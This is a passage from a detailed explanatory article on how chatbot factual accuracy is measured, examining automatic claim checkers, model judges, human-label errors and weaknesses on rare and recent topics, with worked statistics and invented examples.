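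The 77% is also hard to reconcile with the freelancers' agreement rate of about 91%. People who are wrong that often can agree that much only if they make many of the same mistakes. Their instructions may be part of the reason, since they had to reject anything missing from Wikipedia, while SAFE could use the whole web. A freelancer who followed the rules perfectly would still reject a true claim that Wikipedia leaves out, while SAFE could confirm it from another site.

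The preprint's March 2024 abstract said that language models could achieve "superhuman rating performance". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the field's claims, objected that this might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". He compared the claim to calling 1985 chess software superhuman, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. VentureBeat added that a fair test would need expert fact-checkers.

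Marcus was right to object to the word "superhuman", and the researchers dropped it. In the abstract of the conference version of *Long-form factuality in large language models*, they claim only that language models "can outperform crowdsourced human annotators", which the results support. But Marcus's phrase "underpaid crowd worker" is a little unfair to the freelancers, who had named fact-checking as their expertise and earned more than WikiChat's crowdworkers.

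### Subjects from real chats

The FActScore biographies cover only people with Wikipedia pages. WildHallucinations covers more varied subjects, which Zhao and colleagues took from real chats, including Nigeria, the Canon EOS R3 camera and a driving school called Jeyam. The researchers asked 15 models for a paragraph on each subject and ran FActScore's checking steps on the replies. They used the pages they could read from Google's top ten results as evidence, about six per subject.

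Even two models that could search the web, Command R and Command R+, did worse on the subjects without a Wikipedia page. The researchers also estimated each name's rarity from how improbable it was according to a Llama model. Models without search did much worse on rarer names, while models with search declined less.

Claude 3 Haiku had the highest factual precision, 93.4%, but it described only 73% of the subjects. On the 5,891 subjects that all five leading models described, GPT-4o came first with 95.1%. Easy claims extracted from the descriptions, such as that the University of Cambridge is a university, inflate all these figures.

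To get round this, Zhao and colleagues also used a strict score, which gives a description 1 if every claim has support and 0 otherwise. On the same 5,891 subjects, GPT-4o's strict score was only 39.7%. But a strict score magnifies the checker's mistakes. When the researchers reviewed "unsupported" verdicts by hand for 50 subjects, 19% to 27% were wrong, depending on the model.

For GPT-4o, that means the checker wrongly rejected about 1.6% of true claims. GPT-4o's descriptions contained about 27 claims each. If such errors are independent, a perfect description gets full marks with a probability of:

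0.984²⁷ = 0.65

Even a chatbot that never made a mistake would score about 65%. Zhao and colleagues note that the checker's mistakes affect all models about equally, so the ranking of models is still reliable. But the mistakes could still distort the comparison between subjects with and without Wikipedia pages, because evidence is probably harder to find for subjects without them. The hand review covered only rejected claims, so it didn't measure how many false claims the checker accepted.

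### Mistakes in splitting

Some errors arise before the checker looks for evidence. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 57 claims SAFE extracted from a 19-sentence answer about types of knowledge and found problems with 39. Some were too vague to check, such as "The implications are significant", and others repeated each other. For example, SAFE split a sentence about justification by "reason and logic" into one claim about reason and one about logic, then did the same with a later sentence that made the same point. Its relevance filter also removed the definition of a priori knowledge, which the question was about.

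One answer on a philosophical subject is a small and fairly difficult test, but the causes of these problems are general. SAFE splits one sentence at a time, so it can't detect when an essay's conclusion repeats its introduction. Each repeated claim counts in the score. If the Harbour Cup reply mentioned Port Ellery's win three times, the chatbot would get credit for three supported claims for one fact.

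Splitting errors are also difficult to catch automatically. In an example from *CAAFC* (2026), which describes another checker, the splitting step took a claim about British flu and Covid figures and added an implication that the claim didn't contain. The later steps couldn't detect the error. By contrast, when a search returns irrelevant pages, the checker's explanation usually states that the evidence is unrelated to the claim.

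### Checkers from 2025 and 2026

Newer checkers keep the basic design but improve particular steps. *ElementCheck* (2026) groups several of them by what they change. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. DnDScore and VeriFact add missing context to each claim so that it is clear on its own. *FactReasoner* (2025) changes the verdict step by working out which claims and passages support or contradict each other, then judging them together.

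Wan and colleagues' FaStfact changes three steps in automatic claim checking. It splits long stretches of text at once, which reduces repetition. It skips the search when the model is very confident of a verdict. It checks the remaining claims against whole web pages, which averaged about 7,000 words, instead of the search-result snippets of about 24 words that earlier checkers relied on. FaStfact used 5,615 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, compared with 49,622 for SAFE.

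FaStfact was tested on 400 long answers that people had also split into claims and judged. The average score on a variant of F1@K was 0.792 using the human verdicts, 0.780 using FaStfact, 0.899 using VeriScore and 0.960 using SAFE. FaStfact's average was therefore the closest to the human one, but the match is weaker when the answers are separated by type.

| Type of answer | People | FaStfact | Difference |
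|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore biographies | 0.522 | 0.677 | +0.155 |
| General factual questions | 0.802 | 0.776 | −0.026 |
| LongFact | 0.833 | 0.808 | −0.025 |
| Questions for experts | 0.901 | 0.858 | −0.043 |
| Advice and essays | 0.889 | 0.774 | −0.115 |
| All | 0.792 | 0.780 | −0.012 |

The errors cancel again, this time between types of answer, because FaStfact scores the biographies far too high and everything else too low. Its exact verdicts matched the human ones on 69% of claims in the biographies and 85% overall. FActScore chose the subjects of the biographies to include obscure people, so the first row is more relevant than the last to an evaluator interested in rare topics. The comparison with other checkers may also favour FaStfact, because people seem to have corrected its list of claims instead of writing their own.

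Wan and colleagues object that the usual K in F1@K is arbitrary and that the metric doesn't penalize padding. Their variant sets K to the number of claims that people find in the answer itself, and deducts points when the number of supported claims differs from K. An answer that consists of one true claim therefore gets full marks. This is fine for comparing checkers on the same answers, but it defeats the purpose of including recall in a chatbot's score.

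*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) replaced FActScore's commercial models with ones anyone can download, so that other researchers can repeat the results. With Gemma as the judge, the original three systems scored 48.8%, 60.0% and 67.3%. These are reasonable estimates, but they narrow the gap between the worst and best system from 29 points to 18.5. Olmo, another open model, overestimated all three scores by 11 to 25 points.

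The final version uses Olmo to split the text and Gemma to judge it. Its scores for ten chatbots have a correlation above 0.99 with FActScore's, but it gives GPT-4 50.1%, compared with 59.9% and 73.1% from the two original variants. Correlation stays high when every chatbot's score drops in a similar way, so it supports the ranking but doesn't confirm the percentages.

Speed has improved more clearly than accuracy. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained one small model to split an answer into claims and judge them in a single pass. It ran 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. Its scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.94 across chatbots but 0.80 across individual answers. VeriScore is itself a program, so these correlations don't measure agreement with human judges. *EAVer* groups related claims so that one search can serve several, and it needed about 3 searches per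 answer, compared with 107 for SAFE.

*EAVer* also reruns older checkers on the human-labelled FaStfact answers. SAFE passed 66% of the claims that people had marked as unsupported, FActScore 47%, and VeriFastScore and EAVer itself 36% each. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 42% without searching. These figures are rough, because they cover only claims that closely resembled one on the human list, and the older checkers often split the text differently. Even so, SAFE's 66% is hard to reconcile with its being right 93% of the time. Its good result on the FActScore biographies evidently doesn't carry over to other answers and other human labels.

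### Evidence that the search misses

Even a good judge can give a wrong verdict if it is given the wrong passages. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from ChatGPT with passages. In 70% of them, the passages contained no direct evidence, and in another 17% an irrelevant passage had misled the model. ChatGPT had the right passage and misjudged the claim anyway in only 3%. When evidence is missing, a judge may guess. The LLaMA model accepted that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia calls him Canadian.

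More recent tests also find that the search matters, but how much depends on the claims. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), language models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate when given the correct evidence instead of the results of a simple word-matching search. On a set of informally worded climate claims, verdicts were worse with the search results than with no evidence.

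*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traces the evidence for each claim through an automatic checker. When the evidence was easy to find, the search retrieved all of it for 226 of 228 claims. The checker still made 62 errors, 56 of them when it had the full evidence, and extra rounds of searching didn't help. When the evidence was harder to find, more of the errors involved missing evidence. In 37 errors the stored pages didn't contain the evidence, in 28 they contained it but the search missed it, and in only 20 the search found everything. The claims came from public fact-checking collections rather than from chatbots, but claims about rare topics probably resemble the harder case.

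The choice of source can seem unimportant if the test leaves out rare topics. *FactAlign* (2024) ran SAFE's procedure on LongFact with Wikipedia instead of Google, to save money, and concluded that this made very little difference. Its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. Amatya and colleagues' scores fell by about twenty points after a similar switch. Both results can be true, since scores can drop overall without lowering the correlation.

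A checker may label true claims about a rare topic "unsupported" because it can't find evidence for them. Suppose a chatbot is right in 80% of its claims about both a famous tournament and the Harbour Cup. If the search finds support for 95% of the true claims about the famous tournament and 60% of those about the Harbour Cup, a checker that makes no other mistakes will report accuracy of 76% and 48%. The chatbot would seem much less accurate on the rare topic, though the only difference is what people have put online. Reading whole pages helps if the page exists, but Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well when information is scarce or behind a paywall. Zhao and colleagues removed subjects that had no usable web pages, so their test excluded the hardest cases.

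Min and colleagues measured the size of this effect by searching the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about rare people. Three were true, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere that appears in Google Books but not in Wikipedia. If 10% of all unsupported claims about the rarest people were true, ChatGPT's precision for that group would rise from 16% to about 24%. With only 30 claims checked, the true share could be as high as 27%, which would raise precision to about 39%. Both figures are far below the 80% for famous people, so most of the decline in that study was real.

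An automatic checker can distinguish "refuted" claims from those with "not enough evidence". FaStfact gives both verdicts but counts them together as unsupported in its score. Reporting them separately would require no extra checking, and people could then focus on a sample of the "not enough evidence" claims, where a longer search is most likely to change the verdict.

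## When the human labels are wrong

Tests of automatic checkers mostly measure how closely a checker's verdicts match human labels. This match shows how accurate the checker is only if the labels are correct, and on difficult subjects they often aren't. Even when the labels are correct, a checker that agrees with most of them can still produce a final score that is far off.

### High agreement and a wrong score

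Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, tested language models on questions about South Korean fire-safety law. The questions came from a public petition portal, and officers of the National Fire Agency had answered them. GPT-4o judged the models' answers, marking an answer correct if it was accurate and complete enough compared with the official one. To check the judge, two of the researchers marked answers that GPT-4o itself had written.

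| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge and the people agreed on 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3% of the answers. Agreement by chance would be 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.553, so:

κ = (0.883 − 0.553) ÷ (1 − 0.553) = 0.74

The judge gives the system a score of 62.1%, while people give it 72.0%, although many evaluators would accept a judge this accurate. The gap arises because nearly all the judge's disagreements with people are correct answers that it marks wrong. Its specificity is 97%, but its sensitivity is only 85%. It failed some correct answers for being less detailed than the official one, and others for being more detailed.

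If the same number of mistakes had cancelled out, as they largely did in some of the FActScore totals, the score would have been exactly 72.0% and kappa slightly lower, at 0.71. An evaluator checking whether a score is right therefore needs the whole table as well as the agreement rate.

The human verdicts in this study are fairly reliable. The two researchers agreed with a kappa of 0.88, and they had the official answer and the relevant laws in front of them. Human judges often have less information. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labelled 200 claims from the FActScore data. They agreed with each other on 73.0% of the claims, less than either agreed with gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model (76.5% and 77.0%).

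The study's conclusion that the model performs on par with a person is fair, but matching a person is a low standard here. When two people give different verdicts on a claim, at most one is right. The students differed on 27% of the claims, so their average accuracy can't be above 86.5%, and it is lower if they made some of the same mistakes.

### Specialists and hidden test claims

Checking whether people agree can't reveal the mistakes they share. A more direct check is to slip in claims whose answers the researchers already know. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) did this with deep research reports, which are long, cited reports that a search-enabled model writes after reading many sources.

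The experts were PhD students in fields such as control theory, public health and education. Each wrote six research questions in an area where they had published as first author. An open-source system and systems from OpenAI and Google answered with reports, and each expert chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The main test covers 15 reports, which suggests there were only about five experts.

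The researchers picked about 40 sentences per report, favouring those central to the argument or flagged as doubtful by an automatic checker. They treated each sentence as one claim, which counted as supported only if every factual part was supported. About a quarter of the items were hidden claims with known answers. The final test set has 143 of these, 23 true and 120 false.

The true claims are narrow statements, such as a single statistic, and both a language model and a person had checked their cited sources. The false claims are real sentences that the researchers altered to imitate mistakes they had seen in such reports.

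| Type of planted error | Original sentence | Altered sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting sources | Credits two findings on antibiotic resistance to two studies | Swaps the two studies |
| Analysing them | About one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells | One per 300 cells |
| Generalising from them | Persistence was among the factors linked to language learners' listening scores | Persistence was the main factor, and motivation and age had little influence |

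The experts knew that the material contained hidden tests they had to pass to get full pay. Working alone, they still got only 87 of the 143 known-answer claims right (60.8%).

Lack of time doesn't seem to be the main reason. The project took more than 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, including a separate set that in-house annotators checked. That is about 25 minutes per claim over all rounds, compared with one minute for WikiChat's crowdworkers. But in a pilot, the researchers noticed that people's attention faded over long sessions and that they became slower and less reliable just outside their speciality.

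### Models dispute the labels and experts rule

Huang and colleagues then used a form of hybrid judging that they call Audit-then-Score:

1. An automatic checker gives a verdict on every claim.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its evidence and reasoning.
3. An expert compares this argument with the one behind the current label, and keeps or changes the label.
4. The researchers score the checker against the revised labels.

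The experts went through three such audits, each with a stronger checker. The first checker was SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent that can search the web. The other two were versions of DeepFact-Eval, which the researchers built themselves. It reads the whole report for context, summarises the documents it finds and then searches them for specific details.

| Round | Known-answer claims right | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
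|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 86.0% | 247 | 7.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The three audits together took about half as much time as the first round. The researchers also estimated that final accuracy would have been 89.5% if experts had ruled on three quarters of the disputes, and 76.2% if they had ruled on a quarter.

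### Did the experts become more accurate or more suspicious?

Because 120 of the 143 known-answer claims are false, someone who rejected every claim would score 84%. That is higher than the experts scored, either on their own or after the first audit. So part of the improvement could have come from experts growing more suspicious of every claim as models raised objections.

The paper doesn't give separate results for true and false claims, but the totals let us calculate ranges. Working alone, the experts got 87 claims right, so they missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they recognised. After the last audit they had 130 right, so they must have caught at least 107 of the planted errors. Their specificity (the share of planted errors they caught) therefore rose from at most 73% to at least 89%. Their sensitivity (the share of true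 claims they recognised) is unknown, because even after the last audit they may have recognised anywhere from 10 to all 23.

For the same reason, 60.8% does not estimate how often specialists are right about ordinary claims. Without the planted errors, only 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. If the experts recognised every true claim and caught 53% of the false ones, they would be right about 0.73 × 100 + 0.27 × 53 = 87% of claims in that mix. The real figure is probably lower, since they probably misjudged some true claims. But the study is much better evidence that specialists overlook subtle errors than that they are wrong about four claims in ten.

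### Did the models inform the experts or persuade them?

An expert who reads a fluent argument may change a label because the argument sounds good. Huang and colleagues break down what happened when experts saw a model's verdicts on the known-answer claims. Their percentages match the first audit and convert to these counts:

| Expert at first | Model | Expert afterwards | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
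| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The experts evidently weighed the evidence most of the time. They changed their minds to agree with the model in 32 of the 40 cases where it was right and they were wrong, but in only 4 of the 23 where it was wrong and they were right. If they had always copied the model, they would have got 104 claims right instead of 115.

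This is encouraging, but SmolAgents was the weakest of the three checkers, and a stronger model may produce more convincing arguments for its mistakes. The experts also returned to the same claims several times, so some of the improvement may have come from rechecking alone. A comparison group that rechecked its labels without a model's help would have shown how much. The method also can't catch mistakes that the expert and the model share (the last row of the table), because they don't lead to a dispute.

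The researchers didn't tell the experts how good each model was, and warned them that their own verdicts could be wrong, as could the models'. About a month later, the experts labelled the ordinary claims again and gave the same verdict 92.7% of the time. When shown how the researchers had made the known-answer claims, they agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers.

The second check is more useful because it supports the answer key. The first measures consistency. The experts could again see all the models' arguments, so an expert persuaded by a bad argument the first time could easily have been persuaded again. The researchers also tried changing a label only when a model auditor agreed with the expert. This made little difference, raising accuracy from 86% to 88% in the second audit and lowering it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third.

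Huang and colleagues plan to have models make most of the rulings in future versions. They acknowledge that the labels could gradually reflect those models' tendencies, so they will keep testing against the known-answer claims and bring experts back once changes affect more than 5% of the verdicts.

### Scores for automatic checkers on the revised labels

Huang and colleagues used the revised labels to compare checkers, counting "inconclusive" and "contradictory" as unsupported. All the checkers below used GPT-4.1. FIRE is an older checker that keeps searching until it reaches a confident verdict, and GPT-Researcher is a research agent that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking. The specificity figures are approximate and derived from the paper's other results.

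| Checker | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37% | 77% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | 80% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58% | 59% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | 22% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88% | 76% |

About three fifths of the claims were supported, so a checker that marked every claim as supported would have scored about 60%. The three older checkers did worse. They rely on short search-result snippets, but the evidence for a research claim is often spread across a whole paper. GPT-Researcher had the opposite problem and accepted almost any claim on the right topic.

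SAFE also erred in the opposite direction here. On the FaStfact answers it passed 66% of the claims people had marked as unsupported, but here it passed only about 20% of them and rejected most of the supported ones. The scoring rule explains part of this, because a sentence passed only if SAFE found support for every claim in it. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a checker's bias on one kind of text will be the same on another.

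DeepFact-Eval has an advantage in this comparison because its arguments led the experts to change some of the labels. Its lead over GPT-Researcher is probably too large for this to explain fully, but a fairer test would use labels it didn't influence. DeepFact-Eval is also expensive, at an estimated $1.16 per claim. Checking claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

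### Mistakes in older test sets

The researchers also ran DeepFact-Eval on older collections of human-labelled claims and had people review the disagreements. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, its verdicts differed from 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of those, the evidence supplied with the claim didn't support the label. One claim labelled true was that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study behind the claim had found no convincing link for common variants, but its results for a rare variant suggested a higher risk.

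For the other 17, experts compared the two arguments without knowing which came from the model. They preferred the model's in four cases and the original in six, and couldn't decide in seven. Huang and colleagues estimate that DeepFact-Eval's real accuracy on SciFact is 94.7% rather than 84.6%, but this assumes that the undecided cases would split like the others.

On ExpertQA, a set of answers that specialists had labelled, the checking model disagreed with 90 of 200 labels. Experts rechecked 30 of the 90 disagreements without seeing either verdict and agreed with the model in 28. They were allowed to use language models, so their verdicts may share some of the model's mistakes.

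These reviews leave little doubt that the older sets contain many bad labels. They are weaker evidence of the checker's accuracy because, like the review of SAFE's disagreements with crowdworkers, they cover only claims on which the label and the checker disagreed.

### Model judges that agree with each other

Some researchers compare one model judge with another instead of with human labels. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), judges built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 98.2% of 4,160 replies. The researchers read the disagreements and found that Gemini was usually more accurate. The high agreement is good evidence that switching judges would hardly have changed the results, but this comparison can't reveal mistakes that both models make.

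Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, compared both kinds of agreement. They had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students and three model judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then rated how thorough each step of the analysis was from 1 to 5, using the court's own reasoning as a guide.

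The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for several judges and for graded scores. Alpha was 0.41 among the models and only 0.09 among the students. Yet each model's ratings correlated weakly with the students' average, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are consistent with one another but not a valid substitute for people.

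The conclusion is sensible, but the numbers make the models look worse than they may be. The students mostly gave scores of 4 or 5 and were within a point of each other 87% of the time. With so little variation, even small differences produce a low alpha. An average of such ratings is also a poor standard to measure anyone against. If 0.09 is a fair measure of one student's reliability, the reliability of the average of three is:

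3 × 0.09 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23

Even a perfect judge's expected correlation with that average would then be only about √0.23 = 0.48, and GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is not so far below that. The students and the models also ranked the three prompts under test in the same order.

The study covers 22 cases and rates the quality of reasoning, so its figures don't apply to factual claims. It is still a useful warning for fact-checking, because three model judges trained on similar web pages could all mark the same false claim about the Harbour Cup as true.

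### How OpenAI checks its own judge

Developers also use model judges to measure the accuracy of their own chatbots. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released with the model, used a model judge with web access to check replies to prompts typical of real ChatGPT use for errors. By the judge's count, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering had an error rate 65% lower than o3's.

To validate the model judge, people independently assessed claims it had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the judge tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did, which the company took as a reason for confidence in the judge.

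This is the right kind of check, but OpenAI gives too few details for readers to interpret it. It doesn't report how many claims people assessed, how often they agreed with each other, or how many disagreements were settled in the judge's favor. It also doesn't report the share of claims that each side rejected, which heavily affects what 75% agreement means. If the judge and the people each rejected half of the claims, kappa would be 0.5. If the judge rejected 20% and the people 10%, chance alone would produce 74% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.04.

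The finding about disagreements also covers only one kind of mistake. A judge that flags more claims will probably catch more real errors, but it may also flag more true claims. OpenAI doesn't report how often that happened.

In a further test on the LongFact and FActScore prompts, o3 was both the judge and one of the models being compared. OpenAI does not describe a separate human check of o3's verdicts.

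OpenAI's later reports contain less validation. For the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a judge with web access scored replies to three sets of difficult prompts: one resembling ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts, one from conversations in which users had reported an error, and one covering medicine, law and finance. Neither the section on these results nor the corresponding section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, mentions comparing the judge with people. OpenAI may have made such comparisons without publishing them.

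The GPT-6 report does use people's observations in another way, by testing the model on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake and measuring how often it repeats that mistake. The judge therefore has a specific error to look for. But users can flag only the errors they notice, so the conversations probably include few mistakes about subjects users know little about. None of the three reports gives separate results for rare or recent topics.

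### What a validation should report

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) is a good example of detailed reporting. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark short answers, and two people marked 400 of those answers without seeing the model's verdicts. Gemini's kappa was 0.97 with one person and 0.93 with the other, and the two people had a kappa of 0.95 with each other.

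The study also breaks the figures down by question set and by the model that wrote the answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions take several steps to answer, the kappa between the human raters fell to 0.85, although the judge's kappa with one of them was still 0.97. The study suggests that ambiguous reference answers caused the disagreements.

An evaluator testing rare and recent topics could break down the results by topic group in the same way. In this invented example, two people judge 200 claims in each group and resolve their disagreements. A reviewer then rules on every claim where their label differs from the model judge's.

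| | Head | Tail | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims on which the two people first agreed | 188 | 156 | 178 |
| Judge passed, people rejected | 6 | 8 | 17 |
| Judge rejected, people passed | 6 | 42 | 7 |
| Reviewer sided with the judge | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| Reviewer sided with the people | 6 | 20 | 7 |
| Reviewer couldn't decide | 1 | 18 | 2 |

The model judge agrees with the human raters on 86% of claims overall but on only 75% for rare topics, where it scores the chatbot 17 points lower than they do. The reviewer couldn't settle 18 of the disputes on rare topics, so better sources might help more than a better judge. On recent topics, the reviewer sided with the judge in most disputes, perhaps because the raters had relied on outdated pages. An evaluator who treated the raters' verdicts as the truth would have counted those disputes as the judge's errors.

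The reviewer shouldn't know which verdict came from the model. The reviewer should also check a random sample of claims on which the model judge and the human labelers agreed, since both may be wrong.

Known-answer claims are easy to add, even on rare topics. An evaluator who knows nothing about the Harbour Cup can take the article's statement that it was held in June and change the month to May. Half of these claims should be true, so that they measure both sensitivity and specificity well. With 50 true and 50 false claims in each topic group, a measured specificity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

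## Experiments that make model judges fail

Comparing a model judge's verdicts with human verdicts measures how often the judge is wrong, and experiments can help explain why. Researchers change one part of the judge's task, such as the evidence they give it, and keep the claims and the model the same. If the verdicts change, that part is probably the cause.

### Questions the judge can't answer

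Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether a model can mark answers to questions it gets wrong itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, and the researchers added 40 on mathematics and reasoning from an older test. Six models answered all 200. Three people marked each answer, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear human verdict.

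Five of the models then judged the answers, with and without a human-written reference answer. The table gives each judge's kappa with the human verdicts.

| Judge | Questions it got right: no reference | With reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
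| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, every judge agreed less with people on the questions it had got wrong than on those it had got right, and some did little better than chance. With a reference, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.81 on the questions it had got wrong, so those questions were not simply harder to mark. Kappa also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, so comparing results with and without a reference on the same questions is safer than comparing the two groups of questions.

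The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges had an average kappa of 0.69 when given human-written references, 0.61 when given GPT-4o's own human-checked answers, and 0.46 without a reference. When people edited the references to include a mistake, the average fell to 0.21, so a wrong reference was much worse than none. Such mistakes occur in practice, as in the older test, where 15 of the 40 reference answers from GPT-4 were wrong or contained faulty reasoning.

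These judges date from 2024, and many of the questions involve calculation. Newer models can answer more questions, but missing knowledge is still a problem. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (Jiang, Liu and Cao, 2026) found that models struggled to judge financial misinformation without outside evidence.

The problem is worst on rare topics, because the judge and the chatbot have probably learned from similar web pages. The facts that the chatbot gets wrong are often ones the judge doesn't know either. Take an invented judge that works from memory and passes 90% of true claims on any topic. It catches 95% of false claims when it knows the relevant fact and 30% when it doesn't. If it knows 90% of the facts on head topics and 20% on tail topics, its specificity is:

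head: 0.90 × 95 + 0.10 × 30 = 88.5%

tail: 0.20 × 95 + 0.80 × 30 = 43%

If a chatbot's real factual precision were 95% on head topics and 50% on tail topics, this judge would report about 86% and 74%, shrinking the gap from 45 points to about 13. A judge that searches for evidence can make the opposite error, rejecting true claims because it finds no support for them.

### Incomplete reference answers

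A reference answer can also be out of date or leave out other correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied a collection of short answers to general-knowledge questions. Annotators looked up the facts themselves, without seeing the reference answers. The researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in the collection are right.

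During development, they found 26 such answers. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that also saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

Feng and colleagues built a judge called FactForm that accepts an answer if it matches a reference. Otherwise, it uses a short note of facts from Wikipedia, and if the note is inconclusive, it relies on its own knowledge. The program searches for these facts using only the question, so a wrong answer can't affect the search.

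On 384 new answers with clear human verdicts, FactForm took an average of 0.08 points off correct answers, compared with 0.20 for a yes-or-no judge given only the references. But it gave wrong answers more credit, an average of 0.07 points compared with 0.03. An evaluator who mainly wants to catch false answers might prefer the simpler judge. The questions came from general trivia and web searches, so FactForm's advantage may be smaller on topics that Wikipedia barely covers.

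Matching a reply to a reference is much easier when the answer is a whole number. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 graded replies to exam questions with whole-number answers, and it agreed with a rule-based program in 99.3% of about 70,000 cases.

### Claims about recent events

*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models whether claims were true or false and let them reply "unknown". The test contains about 6,000 claims, most of them from fact-checking websites. GPT-4o scored 70.07% on claims from before 2024 and 48.74% on claims from 2025. Its "unknown" replies rose from 7.5% to 29%.

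The study's text calls these scores accuracy, but its table lists them as F1, an average of separate scores for true and false claims. The 48.74% is therefore not the share of newer claims that GPT-4o judged correctly. The correlation between its verdicts and the labels fell from 0.41 to about zero, which is no better than guessing.

The older and newer claims probably also differed in kind. Some of the general-knowledge claims came from test sets published around 2023, so they must be in the older group. Over the whole test, GPT-4o replied "unknown" to 4% of general-knowledge claims and 32% of claims about events. A larger share of claims about events in the newer group would therefore raise its "unknown" rate even if nothing in those claims was new to the model. Yang and colleagues don't say that they matched the two groups by kind of claim or by the share of true claims.

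That share affects F1. GPT-4o scores 64.5% overall but 58.2%, 56.3% and 49.0% on the three kinds of claim in the test. This can happen when one kind contains mostly true claims and another mostly false ones, so a different mix alone could change the score. Older claims may also be easier because the fact-checkers' articles about them were in the training data.

Outdated knowledge probably still caused part of the drop. All seven models did worse on the newer claims, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then relatively new, fell by only 8.6 points. The study can't show how much of GPT-4o's 21-point drop was due to its training cutoff.

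Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a search tool, and its overall score rose from 64.5% to 83.8%. However, to save money, they retested only the claims it had misjudged, so the new score leaves out any mistakes that search might have introduced. Search corrected only 53% of the original errors.

Newer models with search can still accept outdated claims. Gemma 4 31B did so in the October 2026 tests by Walters and colleagues when it didn't open any pages.

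### How much evidence a judge needs

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave model judges the same text with and without its source document. On 1,100 claims with human labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. These scores are balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but using the more expensive judge didn't make up for the missing document.

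Giving a model judge the wrong source can lead to more false complaints than giving it none. In a test on answers to questions, the researchers counted every complaint Gemini raised over three runs. On answers with no errors, it averaged 12.4 complaints without a source, 7.5 with the right source and 20.9 with the source for a different question. It also found more real errors with the wrong source than without one (76% and 61%), apparently because it objected to more of the text. Another language model decided which complaints matched real errors, so these two percentages are less certain than the results on labelled claims.

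This matters most on rare topics, where a search can easily return a page about something else with a similar name.

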